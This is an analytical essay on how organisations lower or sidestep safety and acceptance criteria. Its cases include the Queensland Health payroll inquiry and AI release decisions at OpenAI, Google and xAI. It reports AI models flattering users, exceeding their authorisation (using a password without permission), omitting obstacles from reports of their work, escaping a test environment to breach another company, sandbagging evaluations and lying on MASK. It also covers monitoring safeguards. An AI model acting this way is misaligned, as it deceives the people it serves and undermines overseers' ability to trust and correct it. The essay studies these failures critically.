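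The unfavourable evidence came from staff whose job was to talk to the model before launch and judge its behaviour. Some said it felt slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them, and several were more worried about the model's tone and style.

OpenAI launched the GPT‑4o update because users who had tried it liked it. The rollout finished on 25 April, and by Sunday the 27th the company could see that something was wrong. The model was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

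User approval was an especially poor measure for this update because one of the changes was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI later said that such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the combined changes had weakened the training signal that limited sycophancy. The A/B tests then measured the same kind of ratings. If people reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter them will score well in both training and testing.

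This was not a clear case of goalpost-moving, because the update did not fail any written criterion. OpenAI's published principles for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time, but the release process did not include a test for it. The tests that could block a launch mostly checked for harm by malicious users. The company had no rule for what to do when the testers' judgment conflicted with the metrics, so in practice the testers had to prove that the update was bad.

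OpenAI described the launch as "the wrong call" and concluded that the testers had noticed a blind spot in its other measures. That is easier to see afterwards. Testers may well have had similar misgivings about earlier updates that turned out fine, and a company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little. But a vague doubt is a reason to look more closely, and a specific test for sycophancy might have shown before launch whether this one was justified.

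OpenAI promised to add such a test. It also said it would treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch, even if it had only indirect measurements or testers' impressions to go on and the A/B tests looked good. At least on paper, strong user approval could no longer make up for bad behaviour.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI faced a similar conflict and made the opposite decision. It had been aiming to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and customers would notice that the new model was less prone to "laziness", which means stopping before a task is finished or giving up when something gets in the way.

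However, the model fell short in two other respects. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and on how it described its work to users. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model could continue a task without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when doing so could be unsafe.

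Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness. When asked to update a file it can't access, a lazy model gives up straight away, while a persistent one looks for another route and may end up using a password without permission. A change in behaviour that improves a model's score for persistence can therefore worsen its score for respecting limits.

That makes it dangerous to add the scores together. If a model gains 10 points on persistence and loses 5 on staying within its authorisation, its average goes up. OpenAI avoided this problem by not letting the improvement in laziness offset the other two results. An approver can make this a general rule by setting a separate minimum for each safety criterion, so that high scores elsewhere can't make up for missing one.

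The two decisions differed in the kind of evidence available, and a bad score is much harder to dismiss than a feeling that something is off. In 2025, the doubts were impressions, and there was a large amount of favourable data. In 2026, the new model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which also drew on the *Wall Street Journal*.

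The promises of 2025 may have helped, but OpenAI was also under far more pressure to be careful. Two of its models had broken out of a test environment that summer and breached another company, Hugging Face, and the heads of leading AI companies were publicly discussing a slowdown. The decision shows that OpenAI will sometimes give up a planned release over safety results, but not whether it would do so in a year with less pressure.

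Outsiders also cannot tell exactly what the model failed, because OpenAI did not publish the passing threshold, the model's scores or the names of the two evaluations. The missing details mattered when the next model arrived. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after shelving its predecessor.

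OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra compared it with GPT-6 Astra, the last version released to the public. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the report's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6.2 Astra and a second model, GPT-6.2 Sol, were both "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

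Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra, the shelved model, had fallen short. GPT-6.2 Astra may have been much better than that model and met the same standard despite a small decline from GPT-6 Astra, or OpenAI may have accepted in November a level of performance that it had refused in September. Both explanations fit what the company has published, and knowing the September standard would be enough to decide between them.

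Mowshowitz also doubts that models with similar scores are similarly safe. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Comparisons with the previous model can therefore become weaker evidence of safety over time, even if the developer keeps the same tests and limits.

### Recording the verdict first

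The simplest protection is to record a pass or a fail on the original criteria before discussing anything else. Someone outside the project team should write the entry and circulate it before the meeting. At the hospital, it could be very short:

*Target: no more than 2 missed messages per 1,000 urgent ones. Result: 6 missed of 1,500, or 4 per 1,000. Verdict: fail.*

The entry leaves out the faster answers, the nurses' opinions and the possibility of bad luck. The committee can discuss these once it has accepted the verdict, but it can no longer use them to turn the fail into a pass. "Inconclusive" should be a possible verdict only if the hospital defined it before the pilot. Otherwise, people will use it for any failure they would rather not record.

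This follows the same order as Uhlmann and Cohen's remedy, in which people decided which criteria mattered before they learned whom those criteria would favour. It also makes later changes visible, as the trial registers did for Goldacre and colleagues. It would not have caught the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update, because no criterion covered it. So the person who writes the entry should also include any serious doubts testers have raised, and the committee should answer each one in writing before it looks at measures of user approval.

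Anyone who proposes a new measure should say at the start of the discussion when they thought of it and which other measures they looked at. If the project team examined twelve measures and brought one to the meeting, the record should list all twelve. The committee can then judge how likely it was that at least one would look good by chance.

Its honest options then include refusing the system, or sending it back to the supplier and testing the repaired version on new messages. A repeat test should normally require a repair, because an unchanged system would just get another chance to pass by luck. With the 6,000-message pilot, a system exactly at the limit has a 4.6% chance of passing a single attempt, but a 9% chance of passing at least one of two.

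The committee can also grant a waiver, which keeps the fail on the record beside the reasons for going ahead. If its members come to think that faster answers matter more than a few extra misses, they can write a new criterion that states how many misses they would accept for a given amount of time saved. The system would then have to meet that criterion in a new pilot, on messages that were not used to set it.

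## A documented case: the Queensland Health payroll system

People can still change what counts as a failure after recording one. Queensland Health repeatedly changed its definition before it launched a new payroll system in March 2010, and the launch left many of its staff unpaid or wrongly paid.

Few organisations publish the minutes of such decisions, but a commission of inquiry obtained them in this case. The state's premier, Campbell Newman, gave commissioner Richard Chesterman's report to the Queensland Parliament in August 2013. The commission held 36 days of public hearings and examined 60 witnesses, according to Newman's statement *Queensland Health Payroll System Commission of Inquiry, Report* (2013).

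### The original rule

Queensland Health had about 78,000 staff, and their pay depended on 13 industrial awards and more than 200 allowances. Together these produced about 24,000 combinations of pay rules, according to the Queensland Audit Office's *Information systems governance and control* (2010). The state hired IBM in December 2007, and IBM agreed to replace the old payroll system, LATTICE, by mid-2008 for about A$6.2 million. CorpTech, the state's technology agency, managed the contract. IBM had seats on the project board with officials from Queensland Health and CorpTech, so it had a say in whether its own system passed.

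Before launch, the system had to pass user acceptance testing, in which the customer tries a finished system on realistic tasks. Testers ran pay scenarios, checked whether the pay was correct, and graded the severity of each defect from 1 to 4. A Severity 1 defect was a "showstopper" with no workaround. Severity 2 defects were major, and the test plan gave incorrect payroll results as an example. Severity 3 defects were minor and had a workaround, and Severity 4 defects were cosmetic.

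The team had to resolve every Severity 1 and Severity 2 defect from earlier tests before the system could enter user testing, and every such defect found in user testing before it could leave. The limit of zero was clear, but whether the system met it depended on severity grades that the people who wanted it to pass could change.

The state had already let the system through a gate it had failed. In late 2008, IBM had to show that the system could finish its Sunday payroll run within 8 hours and its Monday run within 6. On 10 December, the Sunday run was taking 8 hours 34 minutes and the Monday run more than 10 hours. A steering committee agreed that IBM had passed "half" of the gate. Two weeks later, with the Sunday run now fast enough, it recommended letting IBM through with a plan to speed up the Monday run. The contract allowed an improvement plan in place of a pass, but IBM had to prove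 the improvement by the end of November. Chesterman called the state's failure to enforce this test "a grave error", because the state gave up its best chance to renegotiate the project.

### How the rule changed

User testing began in January 2009 and went through four phases. The testers found 2,422 defects in all:

| Phase | Dates | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | All defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
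| 1 and 2 | January to April 2009 | not given | not given | 412 |
| 3 | May to August 2009 | not given | 691 | 1,003 |
| 4 | September 2009 to January 2010 | 14 | 805 | 1,007 |

Some of these were not real defects. Brett Cowan, the test manager in the fourth phase, thought about 20% were false or duplicates, and IBM's own testing manager put the figure for Severity 2 defects at about 24%. Reducing the fourth phase's count by 24% would still leave about 600 major defects, and the system was supposed to have none when it entered that phase.

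The third phase started on 6 May 2009 with numerous Severity 2 defects still open, which broke the entry rule. Six days later, according to the minutes, the project board agreed to "disregard all current language – eg severities, defects, buckets, etc". An issue would now be either a "Go-Live problem" or something that could wait until after launch. The project directorate, a lower body that advised the board, would define which was which.

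Under the old terms, a tester graded a defect by what it did, and the rule then determined whether the system could proceed. The new terms changed that judgment, because anyone who called a defect a "Go-Live problem" was saying that it should delay the launch. In a project that is running late, that is much harder to say than that someone's pay is wrong.

James Brown, a CorpTech official, told the inquiry that the board had only wanted to simplify the language, because people were using several definitions. Chesterman rejected this explanation because the test plan already defined the terms, and the board could have told everyone to follow it.

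In practice, people went on using the severity grades, and on 9 July the board revised their definitions, which moved a number of defects from Severity 2 to Severity 3. The Queensland Audit Office reports that the board believed many of these defects had acceptable workarounds and would not cause incorrect pay. The board also narrowed the defects that IBM had to fix before launch to those affecting "pay only".

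The next milestone, on 31 July, required no Severity 1 or 2 defects, "or as determined by the Project Board". Four days earlier, Brown and the head of CorpTech told their superior that the parties had agreed to reclassify some Severity 2 defects as "Severity 3, Priority 0". These defects were now officially minor, but IBM still had to fix them before user testing ended. In September, reviewers from SAP, the company that made the payroll software, found that the parties had even downgraded some Severity 1 issues to Severity 3 to get the system into the fourth phase.

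When that phase began on 3 September, 11 Severity 2 defects remained even after the reclassification. The rule allowed none, but the directorate let the system enter the phase anyway.

The exit rule was the last rule to change. On 24 December 2009, a contract amendment called Change 208 relaxed it, so that the system needed only to be free of Severity 1 defects and to have a "comprehensive management plan" for all the others. The same amendment deemed the system to have passed. Cowan's final report listed 26 known Severity 1 and 2 defects, so the system could not have left testing under the old rule. The new rule also weakened the agreement made in July, because the "Severity 3, Priority 0" defects now needed only a plan.

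### The warning and the launch

The board formally ended user testing on 22 January 2010. Cowan, who worked for the testing firm K. J. Ross & Associates, dated his final report 27 January, but he had sent daily and weekly summaries throughout the phase. He wrote that the state could either delay the launch for a full test of the system and of how its parts worked together, or launch, accept that untested functions might not work, and repair defects while the system was paying people. If it launched without the test, Cowan wrote, "there will be many issues in production", and he could not say how many or how serious.

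User testing had covered about 60% of the ways staff would use the system, and Cowan expected the other 40% to have similar faults. David Manfield, the inquiry's independent expert, said of the report: "I haven't seen such an unequivocal sign of distress in a project."

After the inquiry, the firm's founder, an interested party, wrote in *Evidence of Testing* that the firm had recommended against accepting the system (Ross, 2013). The two options were a milder version of that advice, since one of them was to launch. The board would have found it harder to treat the test report as a choice between risks if it had begun with "fail" under the original rule.

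The board also turned down a test that might have shown whether the new system paid staff correctly. SAP had recommended running the whole payroll through the old and new systems and comparing the results, but the board thought this too large and complex. An earlier, partial comparison had found a discrepancy of A$1.2 million. Another, in February 2010, found a difference of only A$30,000, but it left out casual staff and overtime. It also compared average fortnightly totals instead of individual pays, so one nurse's overpayment could cancel out another's underpayment. Casual staff later reported significant problems with their pay.

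The system went live on 14 March 2010. The first pay run went fairly well, partly because the system did not yet have to process changes to earlier pay periods. The second run was slower, and CorpTech had to bring in two specialists to complete the third. A CorpTech manager said that staff would not have been paid at all without them. The launch led to more than 35,000 payroll anomalies, according to iTnews' *QLD Govt contributed to payroll project 'death spiral'*.

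At least one reclassified defect contributed to this. Testers had found that the rostering software ran slowly when staff published rosters, and graded the problem Severity 2. The parties downgraded it to Severity 3, and IBM had not fixed it by launch. The Queensland Audit Office found that the defect contributed to the slow performance that delayed the loading of rosters for the first pay.

Queensland Health needed about 1,000 people to process its payroll by 2012, up from 650 around the launch. Chesterman cited an estimate that the system would cost about A$1.2 billion over eight years. The lowered criteria do not explain all of that cost. Much of it was wages for payroll staff, and Queensland Health had also moved roster processing from individual hospitals to central offices around the time of the launch.

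### The case for launching

The officials' main defence was that the old system, LATTICE, might collapse and leave 78,000 people without pay. Its supplier had stopped supporting it in 2008, and new pay agreements were hard to build into it. Staff had to correct about 20% of pays in its last eight pay cycles. Paul Lucas (2010), then the health minister, also told parliament that the board had postponed the launch several times because of defects, so it had not approved the new system without scrutiny.

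Philip Hood, whose team maintained LATTICE, told the inquiry that they would have kept it running if the launch had slipped, but that they might have met a fault they could not fix. The director of payroll thought LATTICE could possibly have lasted another six months, but she expected that a delay would mean starting much of the work again, which might take two years.

IBM defended itself differently, arguing that many so-called defects were requirements nobody had told it about. This was partly true, because Queensland Health had never properly set out what it needed, and the parties argued throughout about whether a failed test revealed a fault or amounted to a new request. Some downgrades may have been attempts to get past those arguments.

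Manfield accepted that a project can change a defect's severity if it documents the change well and the board considers it. He also thought a defect with a workaround could generally be downgraded, though it would still need fixing. But he called any change to the severity criteria "a signal for caution" and said changes on this scale were a cause of "great concern".

### Why the commissioner rejected it

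The July reclassification did not meet Manfield's standard. The briefing recorded that the parties had agreed to it, but not why the defects had become less serious. Brown told the inquiry that he had been satisfied by the participation of the people in the working group that had assessed the defects. Chesterman thought Brown should have looked into the reasons himself.

IBM's argument about requirements was no better, because it concerned who should pay for a repair. The board had to decide whether the system would pay people correctly, and wrong pay harms an employee just as much when the cause is a missing requirement as when it is a programming error.

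Chesterman held that the board still had to weigh the risk of LATTICE collapsing, even if it was high, against the risks of the new system. Nobody had seriously looked into other ways to keep LATTICE going, an attitude Manfield called "Plan A or die". The risk assessment that supported the launch mostly repeated one from September 2007, and the directorate never gave the board a considered set of options. The state was also responsible for much of the urgency, because it had known since 2004 that the supplier's support would end.

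The commission of inquiry had the benefit of hindsight, since it knew that the new system had failed and that LATTICE had not. But Cowan gave his warning before the launch, so the finding that the board did not weigh the risks properly seems sound. Chesterman went further and said that any rational assessment would have led to a delay. That is probably right but harder to prove, because nobody had worked out how likely LATTICE was to collapse.

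### What to look for in a project's records

The most useful check is to find the first version of the criteria and recount the failures under its definitions. In Queensland, the official result went from fail to pass while each of the last two phases found about 1,000 defects. Changes to the criteria can be hard to see in later documents. On the morning of the launch, the directorate told the board that "predefined criteria" had been met, although this was true only of the amended criteria.

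Lowering a criterion also makes it harder to refuse approval later. Tony Price, who ran the project team at Queensland Health, said that by March 2010 the criteria gave officials no basis for refusing, because either the system met them or there was a plan for the remaining risk.

The date of a reclassification and the reason for it are also worth checking. One made four days before a milestone deserves more scrutiny than one made when nothing depends on it. A later reader can't check an entry that says only that the parties agreed, so a sound entry would name the defect, describe its effect and the workaround, and say who tried the workaround and how long it took. Somebody should then add up the time all the workarounds take, since Manfield counted the number of workarounds in Queensland as a risk in itself.

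Reading the notes beside the status colours also helps, because they can contain warnings that the colours don't show. In February 2010, a status report marked the process for managing the remaining defects green, next to a warning that there might not be enough time to do the work.

Well-run projects also regrade defects and correct their criteria, so none of these signs proves that a decision was wrong. But some of those changes should make it harder to pass. If every change over several months makes it easier, the most likely explanation is pressure to launch.

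### How far this applies to AI

The inquiry happened because the launch was a disaster. Projects that lower their criteria and then run smoothly rarely get a commission of inquiry, so this case cannot show how often lowering them leads to harm. It is much better evidence of how a series of small, defensible decisions can weaken a strict rule.

The LATTICE defence will usually be weaker for AI. A company that postpones a new model can normally keep offering the old one, and the hospital in the earlier example can have nurses keep reading messages in the order they arrive. An organisation that has already dismissed the staff who did the work, or whose old software is about to stop working, could end up in Queensland's position. It should therefore test its fallback before the pilot, while it still has the option of rejecting a new system that fails.

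Failures may be easier to reclassify with AI than with payroll, however. Pay rules determine whether a payment is correct, even if people disagree about whose fault an error is, but the urgency of a patient's message is partly a matter of opinion. Suppose the supplier reviews the hospital's 6 misses and persuades the committee that 4 of the messages were not urgent. That leaves 2 misses among 1,496 urgent messages, or 1.3 per 1,000, and the system passes.

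All four corrections could be right and the result still misleading, because the supplier has no reason to look for urgent messages that the nurses wrongly labelled as routine. Suppose the nurses also labelled 20,000 messages as routine and were wrong about 1 in 2,000 of them. Then 10 of those messages were actually urgent. If the system ranked 5 of those 10 as routine too, it really missed 7 of 1,506 urgent messages, or 4.6 per 1,000, which is worse than the 4 per 1,000 the hospital started with.

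The hospital could have new nurses recheck the labels on both piles without seeing how the system ranked the messages. If it can't recheck 20,000 routine messages, it should base the verdict on the original labels and record the supplier's objections beside it.

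## Deciding whether a safety rule applies

An organisation can avoid a safety rule without changing its criteria or its failure count by deciding that the rule does not cover the case. Suppose the hospital requires a pilot for every new version of its message-sorting system. After the failed pilot, the supplier delivers software that ranks messages differently, but calls the update a configuration change rather than a new version. If the hospital accepts that description, it does not have to test the software, even though the wording of the rule is unchanged and the rule is still in force.

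A decision that a safety rule doesn't apply is harder to spot than a changed limit, because there is no edit to find and no failed result to explain. An outsider has to compare the rule's wording with the facts of the release. In a few cases, AI developers have published enough of both to make this possible.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, was the first system card in which OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework.

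If a model is rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI must protect it against misuse by outsiders. For "large-scale internal deployment", OpenAI also needs "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment". These guard against the model working against its developers' intentions while employees are using it, for example by deceiving them or sabotaging their research.

OpenAI had built the protections against misuse. For misalignment, its main protection was a system that monitored employees' use of the model, but not in real time. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on the risks of internal use.

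OpenAI argued that the requirement did not apply. In a note in the system card, it wrote that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous. It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. OpenAI had no evidence yet that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

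The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework table's column on risks, where OpenAI explains that a model with both abilities could get around the company's security and monitoring. The column on required safeguards does not mention autonomy. OpenAI can fairly argue that the safeguards exist to deal with the risk described beside them, and that a model without autonomy does not pose that risk.

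Two other passages in the framework count against this reading. In one, OpenAI lists "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims it might make to argue that its safeguards against misalignment are good enough. So the company expected to make that argument inside a Safeguards Report, but in February it used the argument to avoid needing one. The other, an entry on long-range autonomy, already requires a misalignment report when a model is High in any category. If the cybersecurity requirement also covered only autonomous models, it would add very little.

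Long before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on the 2025 version, interpreted the rule literally, describing cybersecurity as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. After the release, Zvi Mowshowitz's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* called the passage unambiguous. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, agreed. OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with California's law on safety frameworks.

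The Midas Project, the watchdog that brought the complaint, argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. The critics have the better reading of the text, and OpenAI had at least two months to change it. In the November 2025 system card for *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, OpenAI wrote that it expected its models to cross the High threshold "in the near future". Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported in December that OpenAI was planning as though every new model could reach that threshold.

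### Opposite defaults in one document

Even on OpenAI's reading, the decision depended on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, and OpenAI had no robust test for that. It used stand-ins such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model completes tasks on the command line. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion.

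The evidence was mixed. The model scored 77.3% on TerminalBench 2.0, up from 64% for the previous Codex model, though OpenAI had not set a score that would indicate autonomy. OpenAI also wrote that the model's attacks on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and US government testers saw it make progress after tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular gave it. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy requires a model to be able to complete something like a serious cyberattack, tricking people along the way if necessary, so a model could program unaided for a day and still fall well short of it.

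OpenAI's handling of uncertainty is harder to defend. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had High cybersecurity capability, but could not rule it out, so it assumed that the model did. It could not reliably measure autonomy either, but assumed that the model lacked it. Mowshowitz praised the first decision and argued that OpenAI should have applied the same principle to autonomy. OpenAI was still researching autonomy and had not set formal thresholds for it, which may explain the difference. But a company that makes a safeguard depend on something it cannot measure has to decide whether it would rather risk applying the safeguard unnecessarily or omitting it when it is needed.

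The argument resumed in July 2026 after the Hugging Face breach, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model. The two models had reportedly operated independently for days. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, who said the models clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. The breach does not prove that OpenAI misjudged GPT-5.3-Codex, because it involved later models. But OpenAI's models appeared to meet the extra condition only about five months after the company interpreted the rule as not requiring the safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex.

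The breach also started a dispute about the Critical level, at which OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown security holes "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, or by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. Johnston and Calvin both thought the models appeared to qualify. Johnston conceded that "all severity levels" might require more serious holes than the models had used, although the wording about new kinds of attack has no such condition.

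OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company had assessed previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was not involved in the breach. It tightened its security and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. "Halt further development" could mean a complete stop, or it could allow OpenAI to continue because it had now specified its safeguards, and the framework leaves OpenAI to decide which reading applies.

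### Google's update to Deep Think

On 12 February 2026, a week after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer reasoning about difficult problems. Google faced a question much like the hospital's about whether the update was new enough to need testing. In its Frontier Safety Framework, Google commits to evaluating an update that brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

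Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the updated Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Midas Project, whose findings Gallagher presents, asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When asked again, Google added that it had run further safety tests, and that these had supported the decision to release the update.

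Gemini 3.1 Pro came out a week later with its own model card, another name for a system card. Gallagher took this as a sign that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. That is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. Google could settle the question by naming the exact model behind each product.

Even if Google's first answer were accurate, it would not settle whether the commitment applies. The commitment depends on capabilities and performance, and both can rise when a company gives the same model more time to think. The comparison with Gemini 3 Pro does exaggerate the effect of the update, because Deep Think was already a slower and more powerful mode, so the right baseline is the previous version of Deep Think. A higher ARC-AGI-2 score is a reason to run safety tests, but it is weak evidence of how they would turn out, because the benchmark doesn't measure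 danger.

The second answer is more reassuring about safety, but it is hard to reconcile with the first. Google had little need for new evaluations if the old ones were enough, and if it ran new ones because performance had risen, it was following its rule and could have said so at launch. Mowshowitz called it unacceptable that Google had released the update without any discussion of safety.

### xAI's limit on lying

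xAI, which makes the Grok models, had a rule with a number in it. In the Risk Management Framework that xAI (2025) issued on 20 August, the company made it a condition of deployment that a model have "a dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that tests whether a model will lie under pressure. As xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) explains, testers put the model in a situation that gives it a reason to lie and record its answer. Then, in a separate, neutral setting, they ask what it believes. The first answer counts as a lie if the model's beliefs are consistent and the answer explicitly contradicts them. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model lies.

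xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), published six days after the framework, reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI said this did not "currently pose serious concerns" because it had built the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. The card does not mention the limit.

The rule has no exception for coding models. xAI also weakened its explanation by acknowledging in the card that people could use the model for general chat, which it gave as its reason for running the tests. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on LessWrong, treated the explanation as an excuse and questioned why a rule about losing control of AI would exclude coding. Gallagher argues that the risk may be greater with coding models because they act as agents, and an agent that lies about its work may already have changed someone's files.

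xAI had a better argument available. Its framework allows that, for some types of release, the expected benefits may outweigh the risks that a benchmark identifies. To use that provision openly, xAI would have had to admit that the model missed the limit and explain which benefits justified releasing it. That would have been a waiver. xAI could also have questioned the test. The LessWrong post, although hostile to xAI, argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. If that is right, the release may have done little harm, but xAI should then have replaced the test it had just chosen.

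Later Grok models came close to the limit. Grok 4.1 Thinking narrowly passed, with a dishonesty rate of 49% in its model card. Gallagher reports this figure as an "honesty rate", which can confuse readers because xAI defines the honesty score as 100% minus the dishonesty rate. An honesty score of 49% would have meant a dishonesty rate of 51%, and the model would have failed.

| Model | MASK dishonesty rate | Under xAI's 50% limit? |
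|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% | Yes |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 71.9% | No |
| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 47% | Yes |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63% | No |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 49% | Yes |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 46% | Yes |

The figures for Grok 4 Fast come from *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, an entry in Microsoft's online catalogue that recommends turning reasoning on to reduce dishonesty. But xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) presents skipping reasoning as a feature for applications that need quick answers. The rule does not specify which mode must pass. Someone who wanted to release the model could count only the better result, although customers could use either mode.

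A pass by one percentage point is also weak evidence. If the 1,000 questions are like a random sample of situations in which a model might lie, the standard error of a 49% score is

√(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000) = 0.016

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 52%. A model that lies in exactly half of such situations would score 49% or lower about 27% of the time. xAI could have accounted for this uncertainty by requiring the whole interval to be below the limit.

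By April 2026, the questions had changed too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports using a modified version of MASK. There may be good reasons to modify a test, but a 50% limit means something different if the new questions are easier or harder. A developer that changes the questions should run an old model on both versions so that readers can compare the results.

### How tests rule out an ability

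Before a developer can release a model without the safeguards attached to any capability threshold, it has to rule out that the model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI's judgement about autonomy was an informal version of this step.

A low score can rule out a dangerous ability only if a model with that ability would almost certainly have scored higher. OpenAI's cybersecurity tests follow this logic. They cover finding and exploiting security holes, doing so consistently, and carrying out a complete attack on a simulated network. OpenAI considers strong results on all of them necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so falling short on any one rules out that rating.

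Each earlier model had failed at least one test, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed them all. It completed 80% of the simulated network scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI had judged GPT-5.2-Codex not consistent enough for a High rating, but the gap between the two models was much smaller on the test that OpenAI associates with consistency. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, a difference of about one challenge in 34.

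The method breaks down as tests saturate, with most new models reaching the top scores. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability. A model with the ability reaches the test's warning score 95% of the time, and a model without it 10% of the time. If the new model stays below the warning score, the chance that it has the ability falls to

(0.2 × 0.05) / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.014

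or 1.4%, which might be low enough to rule it out. Now suppose that models have improved in general, so that 90% of those without the dangerous ability also reach the warning score. If a new model reaches it, the chance that it has the ability is

(0.2 × 0.95) / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.21

The result raised the estimate from 20% to 21%. The developer can't rule out the ability, but it has hardly any more reason to think the model has it than before the test.

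A developer that cannot tell whether a model has crossed a safety threshold can build a harder test or assume that the model has crossed it. Anthropic did the latter with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. In a trial of planning related to biological weapons, people with access to the model scored about two and a half times as high as people without it. Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed its threshold for weapons assistance, but it could not clearly rule this out. It released the model with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, including filters for weapons-related content and better protection against theft. Anthropic called this step "precautionary and provisional" and could remove the safeguards if later tests showed that the model did not need them. It did rule out a need for the next level, ASL-4.

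Low scores can also mislead if a model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The evaluation company Apollo Research found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes sandbagged on subjects such as biology and chemistry. In some cases, the model reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI used two tests to rule out a High rating in self-improvement. The model did slightly worse than its predecessor on one of them, a test of diagnosing real research problems at OpenAI. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to examine the questions that only the old model had answered correctly. The drop may well have been noise, but a developer that relies on a low score should find out what caused it.

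When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts a refusal to answer as a success, so a model cannot look less capable by declining dangerous questions. This doesn't help if a model deliberately gives wrong answers.

### When staff opinion fills the gap

If tests can no longer rule out an ability, the developer may ask its employees instead. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability. Anthropic ruled out that the model had reached the next threshold based mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months.

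Five of the 16 first gave answers suggesting that the model might be near the threshold. Anthropic asked those five to clarify their views, and did not report asking the other 11. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, criticised Anthropic for this but acknowledged that it had been open about what it did. Mowshowitz agreed with Brown, and also quoted Calvin's reply that the criticism applied at least as strongly to OpenAI's judgement about autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

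Following up only with those five has the same flaw as rechecking only the messages the hospital's system missed, because some of the other 11 may have misunderstood the question the opposite way.

Even if 16 people all gave the same answer, many of their colleagues could disagree. If 17% of a large workforce thought the model had crossed the threshold, a random sample of 16 would include none of them about 5% of the time. Colleagues also share information and hopes for the company, so their answers are less independent than this calculation assumes.

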